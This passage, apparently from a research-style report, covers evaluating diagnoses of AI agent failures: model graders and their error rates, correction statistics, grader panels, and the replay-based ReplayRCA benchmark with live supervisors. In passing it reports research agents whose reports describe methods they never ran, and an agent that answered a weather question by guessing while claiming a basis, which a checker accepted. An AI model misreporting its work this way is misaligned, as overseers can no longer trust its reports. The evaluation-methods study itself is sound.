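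Screenshots leave out information too. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether an agent had completed a task on a desktop computer. A model that read the agent's log and screenshots agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while programs that inspected the applications' state agreed on 113. On screen, two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell can look much like entries in two neighbouring cells. The programs reached that level only after Wei and colleagues repaired them, which raised their agreement with people from 85% to 94%.

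### Graders that can run code

A grader with access to the agent's files can also run the code and tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang tested how much this helps, using a system called AutoTriage that investigates why a coding agent failed and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. A task can be at fault because its instructions are ambiguous, its tests give inconsistent results or its environment is broken. AutoTriage is a diagnostician in this report's terms, but a grader checking its conclusion would need the same evidence.

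Hu and colleagues tested three models at three levels of access, for nine configurations. A model could have the text alone, permission to read files, or an isolated sandbox where it could run code and tests. On a software engineering benchmark, human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.929. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 against the human labels. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers 158 cases from two benchmarks and reports human agreement above 0.84, so annotators probably agreed less on the second benchmark.

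The benefit of running code depended on the model. The weaker models blamed the task too often, making plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the cause of the failure. Such a defence can be hard to dismiss because tasks are faulty quite often. *Veritas* (2026) confirmed defects by execution in the automatic checkers of 27 of 82 tasks in one benchmark. But most of the defects found across its six benchmarks made checkers too lenient, which doesn't explain why a run failed. A defence of the agent needs a checker that is too strict, as in another benchmark, where the checkers for 47 of 500 tasks rejected a correct answer after a change of wording.

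Models can also blame their own code for problems in the benchmark. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, GPT-5.4 tended to do this once it had access to the system that runs the tests, but Gemini mostly did not. No single correction for bias will therefore suit every grader, and each one needs to be tested on both failures caused by the model's code and failures caused by the benchmark.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diagnoses agreed more closely with experts' when the diagnosing agent could open the project's files. The research agents being diagnosed carried out whole projects, and their final reports could describe methods they had never run. On 50 runs, Claude Opus 5 read the transcript in a single call and agreed with experts on which of 45 failure patterns were present at a kappa of 0.53. A diagnosing agent that could open every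 file and run code reached 0.75. For broader root causes, the kappas were 0.62 and 0.83. The diagnosing agent also had a detailed rubric and an automatic check that sent weak analyses back for another attempt, so file access may not account for the whole gain.

Running code helps less when a model already judges well from reading. Berman and colleagues let models run the simulations after they had given a first verdict. Accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended thinking, but by only 1.9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had scored 93% from reading alone. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), adding the records of an agent's run raised the share of benchmark defects that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7% on one benchmark, but gave mixed results on another.

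Running code can also show that something is wrong without showing why. Gemini 2.5 Flash often detected that a simulation's values were growing out of control but attributed this to the wrong part of the code, missing the flipped sign that caused it. When the code had misleading comments and the model didn't use extended thinking, it classified only 25% of the valid programs as valid, even after running them. A failed test is evidence of a fault, but the diagnosis still has to explain why that fault produced that result.

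### A working order

The quickest check is whether the evidence cited in a diagnosis exists. In the refund run, the order record rules out the delivery-date diagnosis, and the 10 percent rate in the policy the agent opened rules out the misreading diagnosis. The vague diagnosis cites no evidence, so the grader should ask for some or mark the diagnosis unsupported.

This check is easier if the diagnostician has to cite specific evidence. Fei and colleagues require a log line, file name, piece of code or precise value for every problem reported. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also recommends showing the step or file behind each label. Its tool agreed with people on the broad cause of 117 out of 125 failures and on the exact cause of 111. Most of its mistakes were mix-ups between similar categories that a reader could tell apart by looking at the evidence.

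Programs can do some of this checking. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), programs caught more flaws in explanations of security vulnerabilities than a cautious model grader did, and raised fewer false alarms than an aggressive one. Neither programs nor models reliably spotted unsupported assumptions.

A general rating of how well the evidence supports a conclusion is less useful than the answer to a narrow question. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), general ratings by people and models had a weighted kappa of just 0.116 over 50 cases. The ratings were within one point of each other in 98% of cases, so they may have varied too little for kappa to be informative. A narrow question such as "How many days late does the order record show?" avoids the problem.

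Next, the grader should repeat any quick calculation, search or test that the diagnosis relies on. For example, the grader can confirm that 10 percent of $80 is $8 and search the company's documents to see whether the 2026 policy grants 20 percent. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx, which checks a run step by step and keeps a log of the evidence, was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating failures than simpler prompting methods. But a correct calculation proves little by itself, since the arithmetic in the delivery-date diagnosis is also correct. Replaying the whole run with a correction is a stronger test, but it takes more work and can wait until the quick checks are done.

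If a diagnosis passes these checks, the grader should still write down the most plausible other cause and find a fact that would distinguish the two. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* describes a system that passes on the evidence for competing causes along with the leading one, and treats the diagnosis as a hypothesis that later runs can refute. In the refund case, the 2026 policy may not yet have applied when the customer placed the order. If so, $8 was the right amount and the agent did nothing wrong. Comparing the order date with the date the policy took effect would settle it. Considering at least one cause in the agent and one in the task also helps counter a grader's habit of blaming one or the other.

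The grader should finish these checks before giving a verdict. Mahmud found that asking for the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by an average of eight points across three models. In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict first and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion.

The grader also needs a "cannot tell" option and clear rules for using it. Mahmud let every model abstain, but the published error rates imply at most about one abstention or unusable answer in 2,736 verdicts, even though some models were wrong 30% of the time. It is better to tell the grader to abstain whenever a required claim depends on evidence it doesn't have, and to name that evidence. A grader that has only the refund transcript should answer "cannot tell" and ask for the 2026 policy, even though the diagnosis is correct.

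## Measuring the grader's own errors

A grader can misjudge a diagnosis, so before relying on one, someone should compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of diagnoses. Published checks usually report how often the two agree. But if nearly every diagnosis in the sample is good, high agreement doesn't show that the grader can recognize a bad one.

### A validation with almost nothing to catch

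Porbeck and colleagues also used their study of 24 bug explanations to test whether models could replace the 12 human graders. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, wrote three explanations for each of eight bugs. The human graders, mostly graduate students in computer science, read a short description of each bug's true cause before grading. A program can check two of the six criteria, readability and references to the code. People and models marked the other four pass or fail: whether the explanation identified the problem, gave a clear causal chain, suggested something a developer could act on, and was brief.

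The model graders were gpt-5-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each graded every explanation 12 times, once for each participant, which gave 288 comparisons per criterion. On average, the models matched the human labels 86% of the time on identifying the problem, 74% on the causal chain and 88% on actionability. The paper concludes that models are a reliable proxy for people on all three criteria.

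However, the participants had passed 91.0% of the explanations on identifying the problem. A grader that passed every explanation would have agreed with them 91.0% of the time, more often than any of the three models did.

| Criterion | gpt-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Always "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 81.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Clear causal chain | 70.8% | 75.3% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
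| Actionable | 84.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Brief | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Grok ties with the rule on actionability because it passed everything. Only gpt-5-mini beats the rule, and only on brevity, by one label out of 288.

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts. Participants gave 26 "fail" labels for identifying the problem, and the models passed 21 to 23 of those cases. The models also passed 56 to 62 of the 63 cases that participants failed on the causal chain. The reconstructed counts give a kappa of only 0.06 to 0.16 for identifying the problem.

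Most participants had passed the explanations in question, so it would be unfair to conclude that the models accept more than 80% of wrong explanations. For each explanation, the paper takes the share of the 12 votes that went to the more popular answer, then averages these shares. On the first three criteria, this average equals the overall pass rate to three decimal places, which is possible only if "pass" got at least half the votes on every explanation. A single explanation with seven fails and five passes would have raised the average by 0.007.

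No majority of participants failed any of the 24 explanations on these criteria, so a model that passed them all may have been right every time. The study contains no agreed examples of a wrong explanation, so it can't show whether the models would catch one. A majority did fail some explanations on brevity. Participants passed 58% of the explanations on that criterion, while the models passed between 84% and 99%.

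Kappa can't establish how often a grader errs, because it depends on the mix of cases. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistic similar to kappa of at most 0.15 for three models' ratings of how realistic some simulated tests were, and attributes the low figure to the narrow range of most of the ratings.

### Evidence from repairs

The better evidence for model graders in Porbeck and colleagues' paper comes from an experiment on 12 bugs. A model wrote explanations from various combinations of code, tests and other debugging information, scored each one from 0 to 6 on the six criteria, and then tried to repair the bug with the explanation in its prompt. These are the shares of successful repairs when explanations drew on three sources of information:

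| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scored quarter | Highest-scored quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |

The scores clearly carry some information. Part of the gap may come from the bugs themselves, because an easy bug probably gets both a better explanation and a successful repair. The evidence that bad explanations do harm is weaker, because DeepSeek's 50.0% comes from only 36 attempts and has a 95% interval of about 34% to 66%.

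A grader can also rank explanations well and still pass most of the wrong ones if the pass mark is too low. The repair results are therefore a good reason to prefer a high-scored explanation to a low-scored one, but they don't show how often passing explanations are correct.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Measuring the grader's errors requires two separate rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong diagnoses that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct diagnoses that it fails.

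*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on a task close to diagnosis. Fourteen models graded feedback on students' faulty Python programs, where each item pointed out a mistake or suggested a fix. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid items but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. Accepting so many invalid items barely lowers raw accuracy, because people had marked only about 7.5% of the items invalid. A grader with exactly those two rates would agree with people about 91% of the time, and a grader that accepted every item would agree about 92.5% of the time.

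Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid items, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. All 14 models missed the same 26% of the invalid items.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of models checked a grammar benchmark for faulty items. It was 94.9% accurate but found only 11% of the faults. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead rated each sentence from 1 to 5, it found 52% of the faults, but only 13% of its flags were right. A stricter grader is not necessarily better, so a validation should always report both the share of faults found and the share of flags that were right.

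The share of a grader's errors that are false acceptances depends on how many wrong answers were in the test as well as on the grader, so it is a poor substitute for the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a share of 60% to 65% for its three best small graders.

### What an acceptance is worth

Even when a grader's error rates stay the same, the share of its accepted diagnoses that are correct depends on how many diagnoses were correct to begin with. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. If 300 out of 1,000 diagnoses are correct, it accepts 270 of those and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. Only 270 of the 410 accepted diagnoses, or about 66%, are correct.

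| Correct before grading | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 95% |

A team might validate this grader on easy failures, where 80% of diagnoses are correct, and find that the diagnoses it accepts are nearly always right. If the team then used it on hard failures, where 10% are correct, two out of three accepted diagnoses would be wrong. Anyone who knows both of the grader's error rates can redo this calculation for their own failures, but they can't do it from a single accuracy figure.

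The error rates can change too, because some wrong diagnoses are easier to reject than others. In the refund run, most graders would probably reject the vague diagnosis, but more would accept the misreading diagnosis, which names the right step and document. False acceptance is therefore worth reporting separately for vague diagnoses, diagnoses of the wrong step, and diagnoses that give the wrong reason for the right step.

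### Choosing the validation sample

The false acceptance rate comes only from the wrong diagnoses, so their number determines how precise it is. If a grader accepts 20% of the wrong diagnoses in a sample, the 95% intervals are as follows:

| Wrong diagnoses in the sample | Number accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 9% to 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

If one diagnosis in ten is wrong, people would have to label about 1,000 at random to find 100 wrong ones. With a smaller sample, a grader could reject all 30 wrong diagnoses it sees and still have a false acceptance rate of about 11%.

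The easiest remedy is to add wrong diagnoses on purpose, either by taking them from weaker diagnosticians or by changing one claim in a correct diagnosis. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something similar with factual claims. Graders with reference texts accepted all 300 clean claims and 42 of 300 altered ones, a false acceptance rate of 14% (interval about 11% to 18%). The reference texts did not mention the added falsehoods, so graders that looked only for contradictions accepted many of them. An earlier version of the analysis reported a rate of zero because a simulation used the correct labels in place of the graders' verdicts.

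As with planted faults in runs, it is best to include natural errors too and report their rate separately.

A pilot with ten correct and ten wrong diagnoses can show how to divide the remaining labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an approximate rule for this:

wrong diagnoses / correct diagnoses ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(f / r)

Here p is the share of all diagnoses that the grader passes, f is its false acceptance rate and r is its false rejection rate. The grader that passed 410 of 1,000 diagnoses has f = 0.2 and r = 0.1, so the sample should contain about two wrong diagnoses for every correct one.

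People should label the final verdict as well as any intermediate ones, because a grading procedure can get most of its small decisions right and still combine them badly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates only final labels for this reason. If a rubric has six required items and the grader marks each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will pass only about 74% of the diagnoses that meet all six.

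Using the validation sample to improve the grader's prompt makes the grader's measured error rates too low, because the grader then fits those particular cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers it cheating to make even informal changes after looking at disagreements.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once both error rates are known, it is possible to estimate how many diagnoses are really correct. The grader's passes consist of the correct diagnoses it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

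p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)f

where θ is the true share of correct diagnoses. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (1 − r − f)

Suppose a grader passes 70% of diagnoses, wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 40% of the wrong ones. The share of diagnoses that are actually correct is then (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.40) = 60%. Out of 100 diagnoses, the grader would pass 54 of the 60 correct ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, which matches the 70% pass rate. Lee and colleagues take this formula from a 1978 method for imperfect medical screening tests.

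The denominator, 1 − r − f, measures how well the grader separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. When it is small, any error in the estimated rates has a large effect on the result. Lee and colleagues therefore give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the error rates. In its simplest form, the standard error is

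√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (1 − r − f)

where n is the number of diagnoses graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct diagnoses that people labelled.

A second method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only for an adjustment:

estimate = share people passed + λ × (grader's pass rate on the rest − grader's pass rate on the labelled sample)

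The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match people's, and it is near zero for a useless grader. In an example where λ is about 0.57, people pass 60% of a random sample, and the grader passes 72% of that sample and 70% of the remaining diagnoses. The estimated pass rate is then 60 + 0.57 × (70 − 72), or about 58.9%.

Suppose the grader has marked 1,000 diagnoses, and people label a random 200 of them. If every estimate happened to match the true rates, the results would be:

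| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw pass rate | 70% | 67% to 73% |
| Correction by error rates | 60% | 48% to 72% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 54% to 66% |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true value. Correcting the raw rate for the grader's error rates removes the bias, but does worse than using the human labels alone. Grading more diagnoses would hardly help, because the corrected interval would still be about 21 points wide even with an unlimited number.

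Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be for the correction to beat human labels alone. If the grader's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% even in the most favourable case, where half the diagnoses are correct. None of the seven models they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. In one of their examples, about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide, but that example is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval is cut off at zero. Their intervals on the chatbot data were 18 to 27 points wide.

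Prediction-powered inference helps only a little here, making 200 human labels as informative as about 259. Arawjo suggests using it when the squared correlation between the grader's scores and people's is at least 0.4, where each label counts as about one and a half. This grader's squared correlation is 0.29, which is short of that threshold but above 0.2, the level below which Arawjo advises discarding the grader's scores. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes getting more from the same number of human ratings by assigning more of them to the kinds of case where the grader's ratings are least predictive.

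Correction by error rates still works when the share of correct diagnoses changes, as long as the grader's error rates on correct and on wrong diagnoses stay the same. A team could measure those rates once, on a sample rich in wrong diagnoses, and apply them to later batches. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a random sample from each batch.

Neither method makes any individual verdict more reliable. Jain and colleagues used human labels on five models' feedback to estimate each grader's error rates, then predicted what share of a sixth model's feedback was valid. Their largest error averaged 1.2 percentage points, compared with 15.8 without human labels. Although the estimate was accurate, most of the graders would still accept most invalid feedback.

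### Comparing two diagnosticians

Reusing error rates is riskier when a team compares two diagnosticians, because a grader may judge one more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

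The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with 1 − r − f at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large. On mathematics questions, the grader's error rates for the two models looked similar enough to use one correction for both, but that correction gave a difference of 8.9 points when the true difference was 0.3. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the grader is poor, instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

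High agreement doesn't remove this problem. In one of Arawjo's simulations, using a grader with a kappa of 0.81 led the statistical test to find a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A grader can agree closely with people and still slightly favour long explanations, which is enough to make the wordier of two equally good diagnosticians score higher.

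To correct a comparison between systems, Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each. But if a fifth of a diagnostician's diagnoses are wrong, 30 labels will include only about six wrong ones, too few to estimate the grader's false acceptance rate.

### Repeated runs and panels of graders

A grader may give different verdicts on the same diagnosis, especially at a high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

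A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that errors across repeated runs of the same Qwen model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. For the smallest model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Different models also share errors, as the three that marked psychology assignments did. If n graders have an average error correlation of ρ, a common estimate of how many independent votes they are worth is

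n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and *SynthAVE* (2026) all apply it to panels of models:

| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
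| Kohli | nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Evidence is mixed on whether to choose graders from different families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between graders was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, where the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. Their three leading models were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more independent but did not reliably make its majority verdict more accurate.

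A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong surprisingly often. Kohli's nine graders judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If the graders had made their errors independently, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. None of these studies tested graders on diagnoses, but the results suggest that a grader from another company may still share the diagnostician's mistake.

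Panels can also make a comparison look more certain than it is if each vote is treated as a separate observation, so that ten graders' votes on 100 cases count as 1,000 observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting votes separately produced a significant difference that disappeared when each case counted once.

Jain and colleagues improved on a majority vote by rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models objected. The panel then caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, up from 19.2%, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and the threshold was chosen using human labels, so it needs checking on new cases.

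### When the grader changes

A grader's error rates apply only to the version that was tested. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same school essays. The average mark shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One model's provider withdrew it during the study. A team that changed graders between two batches of diagnoses could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the diagnostician's performance.

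Regrading a fixed set of labelled cases after every update can reveal changes in the grader. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100. A fixed set for pass-or-fail verdicts on diagnoses would probably have to be larger. It must also include plenty of wrong diagnoses, because correct ones can't show that a new version has become more lenient towards wrong ones.

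## Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

All the grading described so far depends on someone reading the diagnosis well. The alternative is to act on the diagnosis, let the agent continue, and see whether the failure goes away.

### ReplayRCA step by step

Canale and Soulis built their benchmark, ReplayRCA, on this idea, and no person or model grades anything in it. In its simulated back office, a program checks whether the final records are exactly right. Each diagnosis goes through the same test:

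1. The diagnostician reads the whole failed run. It knows that the run failed but not what the checking program found. It names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software rebuilds the situation before that step by repeating every earlier action, and confirms that each result matches the recording byte for byte.
3. It carries out the replacement action, shows the agent the result, and lets the same agent continue alone. It does this five times, because the agent's choices vary.
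4. It does the same five times with the agent's original action at that step. These runs are the paired placebo.

The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Here t is the chosen step, a_t is the original action, a′ is the replacement, and k is 5. Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a diagnostician replaces step 4 of the $8 refund run with opening the 2026 policy, and the agent then pays $16 all five times. When step 4 opens the 2024 policy again, as in the original run, the agent might still find the newer policy and pay $16 in one run out of five. The causal repair would be 100% − 20%, or +80 percentage points.

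The subtraction matters because agents often succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A diagnostician that picked steps at random would therefore appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures if the placebo result were not subtracted. After the subtraction, the score for random steps was −0.6.

The placebo removed only about 6 points on average from the scores of the models that Canale and Soulis tested, although they describe the 27.7% as the amount it removes from every score. The models mostly chose late steps, where the agent rarely recovered unaided. The placebo would matter more against a diagnostician that had learned to pick early steps and so give the agent another chance.

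### Results on 62 failures

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. These are five of them:

| Model | Success after replacement | Causal repair | Chose the step most other models chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | +42.3 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | 68% |

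Grok scored highest of the 13 models and Haiku lowest, but none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their top reasoning setting, and Haiku scored 15.2 points higher when it ran at that setting. Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model.

The last column approximates a benchmark that uses the models' majority choice as its reference answer. GPT-6 Astra would rank first on that benchmark but ranked eighth on causal repair. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.43.

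This is weaker evidence against reference answers than it looks, because the repair ranking is unstable. Rankings from two random halves of the failures had an average correlation of 0.47. Agreement was also informative about individual diagnoses, since repairs at the step most other models chose averaged +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 at other steps.

A model's average score is much steadier than its score on any one failure. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the 62 failures twice under the same conditions. Its averages were +37.1 and +33.5, but it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average.

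### Thirteen diagnoses of one refund task

A small change in a diagnosis can matter a lot, as one run shows. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued its last four refunds at steps 39 to 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. The only error the checking program reported was a missing or incomplete email, so the refunds must have been right.

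| Diagnosticians | Step | Replacement | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 43 | a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Two models | 43 | a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5 | 34 | look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
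| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | refund €12.26, not €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini's diagnosis attributed the failure to a correct refund, and its replacement made the refund wrong. In the placebo, the agent repeated its original refund at step 42, then wrote a new email and succeeded three times out of five, which shows that Gemini's replacement did harm. Without the placebo, the diagnosis would have scored zero, the same as one that made no difference.

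The repairs at step 34 are harder to interpret. Looking up an order has no obvious connection with a faulty email, yet three of the five continuations after it succeeded. This could be luck. If two actions are equally good and three of their ten continuations succeed, all three successes will follow the same action one time in six. Five successes after one action and one after the other, as in the top row, would happen by luck about one time in 21. Five continuations per action are enough for an average over 62 failures, but they are only a rough test of a single diagnosis.

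### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis tested whether models that explain failures well are also good at preventing them by having models supervise the same runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once. It didn't know whether the run would fail, and the test included 25 successful runs along with the 62 failures.

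| Model | Explaining afterwards | Intervening live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of −23 to −5. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Since one of the four models showed a clear drop, a good record of explaining failures is not a safe basis for choosing a live supervisor.

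### What a successful repair leaves open

ReplayRCA's prompt asks for a diagnosis of one to three sentences, but only the action counts towards the score, whereas in Porbeck and colleagues' experiment the explanation itself guided the repair. The action also does not have to undo the original cause. Replacing step 6 of the $8 run with a refund of $16 would fix the amount whatever had gone wrong before. Replacements that redid the faulty operation in this way averaged +46.5 points, and those that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged +41.1. Canale and Soulis recommend that anyone studying why agents fail add labels. Always blaming the last step did very well on Naagarajan and Streif's omission-heavy sets, but on this test GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it had to act at the last step.

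A failed repair doesn't prove a diagnosis wrong either. On the 13 failures where the checking program found at least three kinds of error, repairs gained only 13.4 points on average. Someone could describe one of those errors perfectly and still score zero, because one action can't correct them all.

The failure must also recur. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and then succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced just three repeated failures in 210 first attempts. None passed the replay check, because the agent recovered in 60% to 80% of the replays. As agents improve, more of their failures may be occasional ones that this test can't use.

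Even if a failure disappears, the agent may have failed in a different way or guessed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures on web tasks. When they reran a whole task, the same failure came back 68% of the time, but up to three reruns produced a success in only 6.9% of cases. Most reruns that avoided the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way.

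One of their tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages the agent extracted did not contain the observations. In a rerun, the agent still lacked the observations but answered 30%, saying that it was relying on general weather patterns. The checking program accepted the answer.

### Restoring the situation exactly

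A replay is a fair test only if the agent continues from the same situation it was in during the original run, which is hard to guarantee. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a test environment whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

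Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed this problem, so at least one comparison has to be with the original run. The final outcomes never changed, but a scripted agent made all the choices in this experiment. A language model might respond to a different tool error with different actions.

Checks can also be too strict. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 passed a check of all printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 passed. Most of the original rejections were caused by differences in the printed expiry times of login tokens, and nearly all of those runs still ended with the right database and test results.

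Two reconstructions of another run passed every check but differed. One had issued the same login token 20 times, and the other 20 different tokens. After a logout, the first token still worked in only one of the reconstructions. An agent that later used that token would have succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

ReplayRCA avoids most of these problems because its environment is deterministic. Real services are harder to restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia returned a "too many requests" error instead of the original page. A replay could do more harm by repeating a real action, such as sending a customer a second refund.

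### Other replay methods and their costs

ReplayRCA needs up to ten continuations per diagnosis. The whole study used 6,258 continuations of about six steps each, and the models read 822 million tokens. Other methods save work by leaving out part of the test.

Luan and colleagues replay the agent's recorded results up to a suspicious step, then add a repair instruction and let the agent continue live. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for an intervention at a random step. The random-step group received no information about what had gone wrong, so the gain comes from the choice of step and the repair instruction together.

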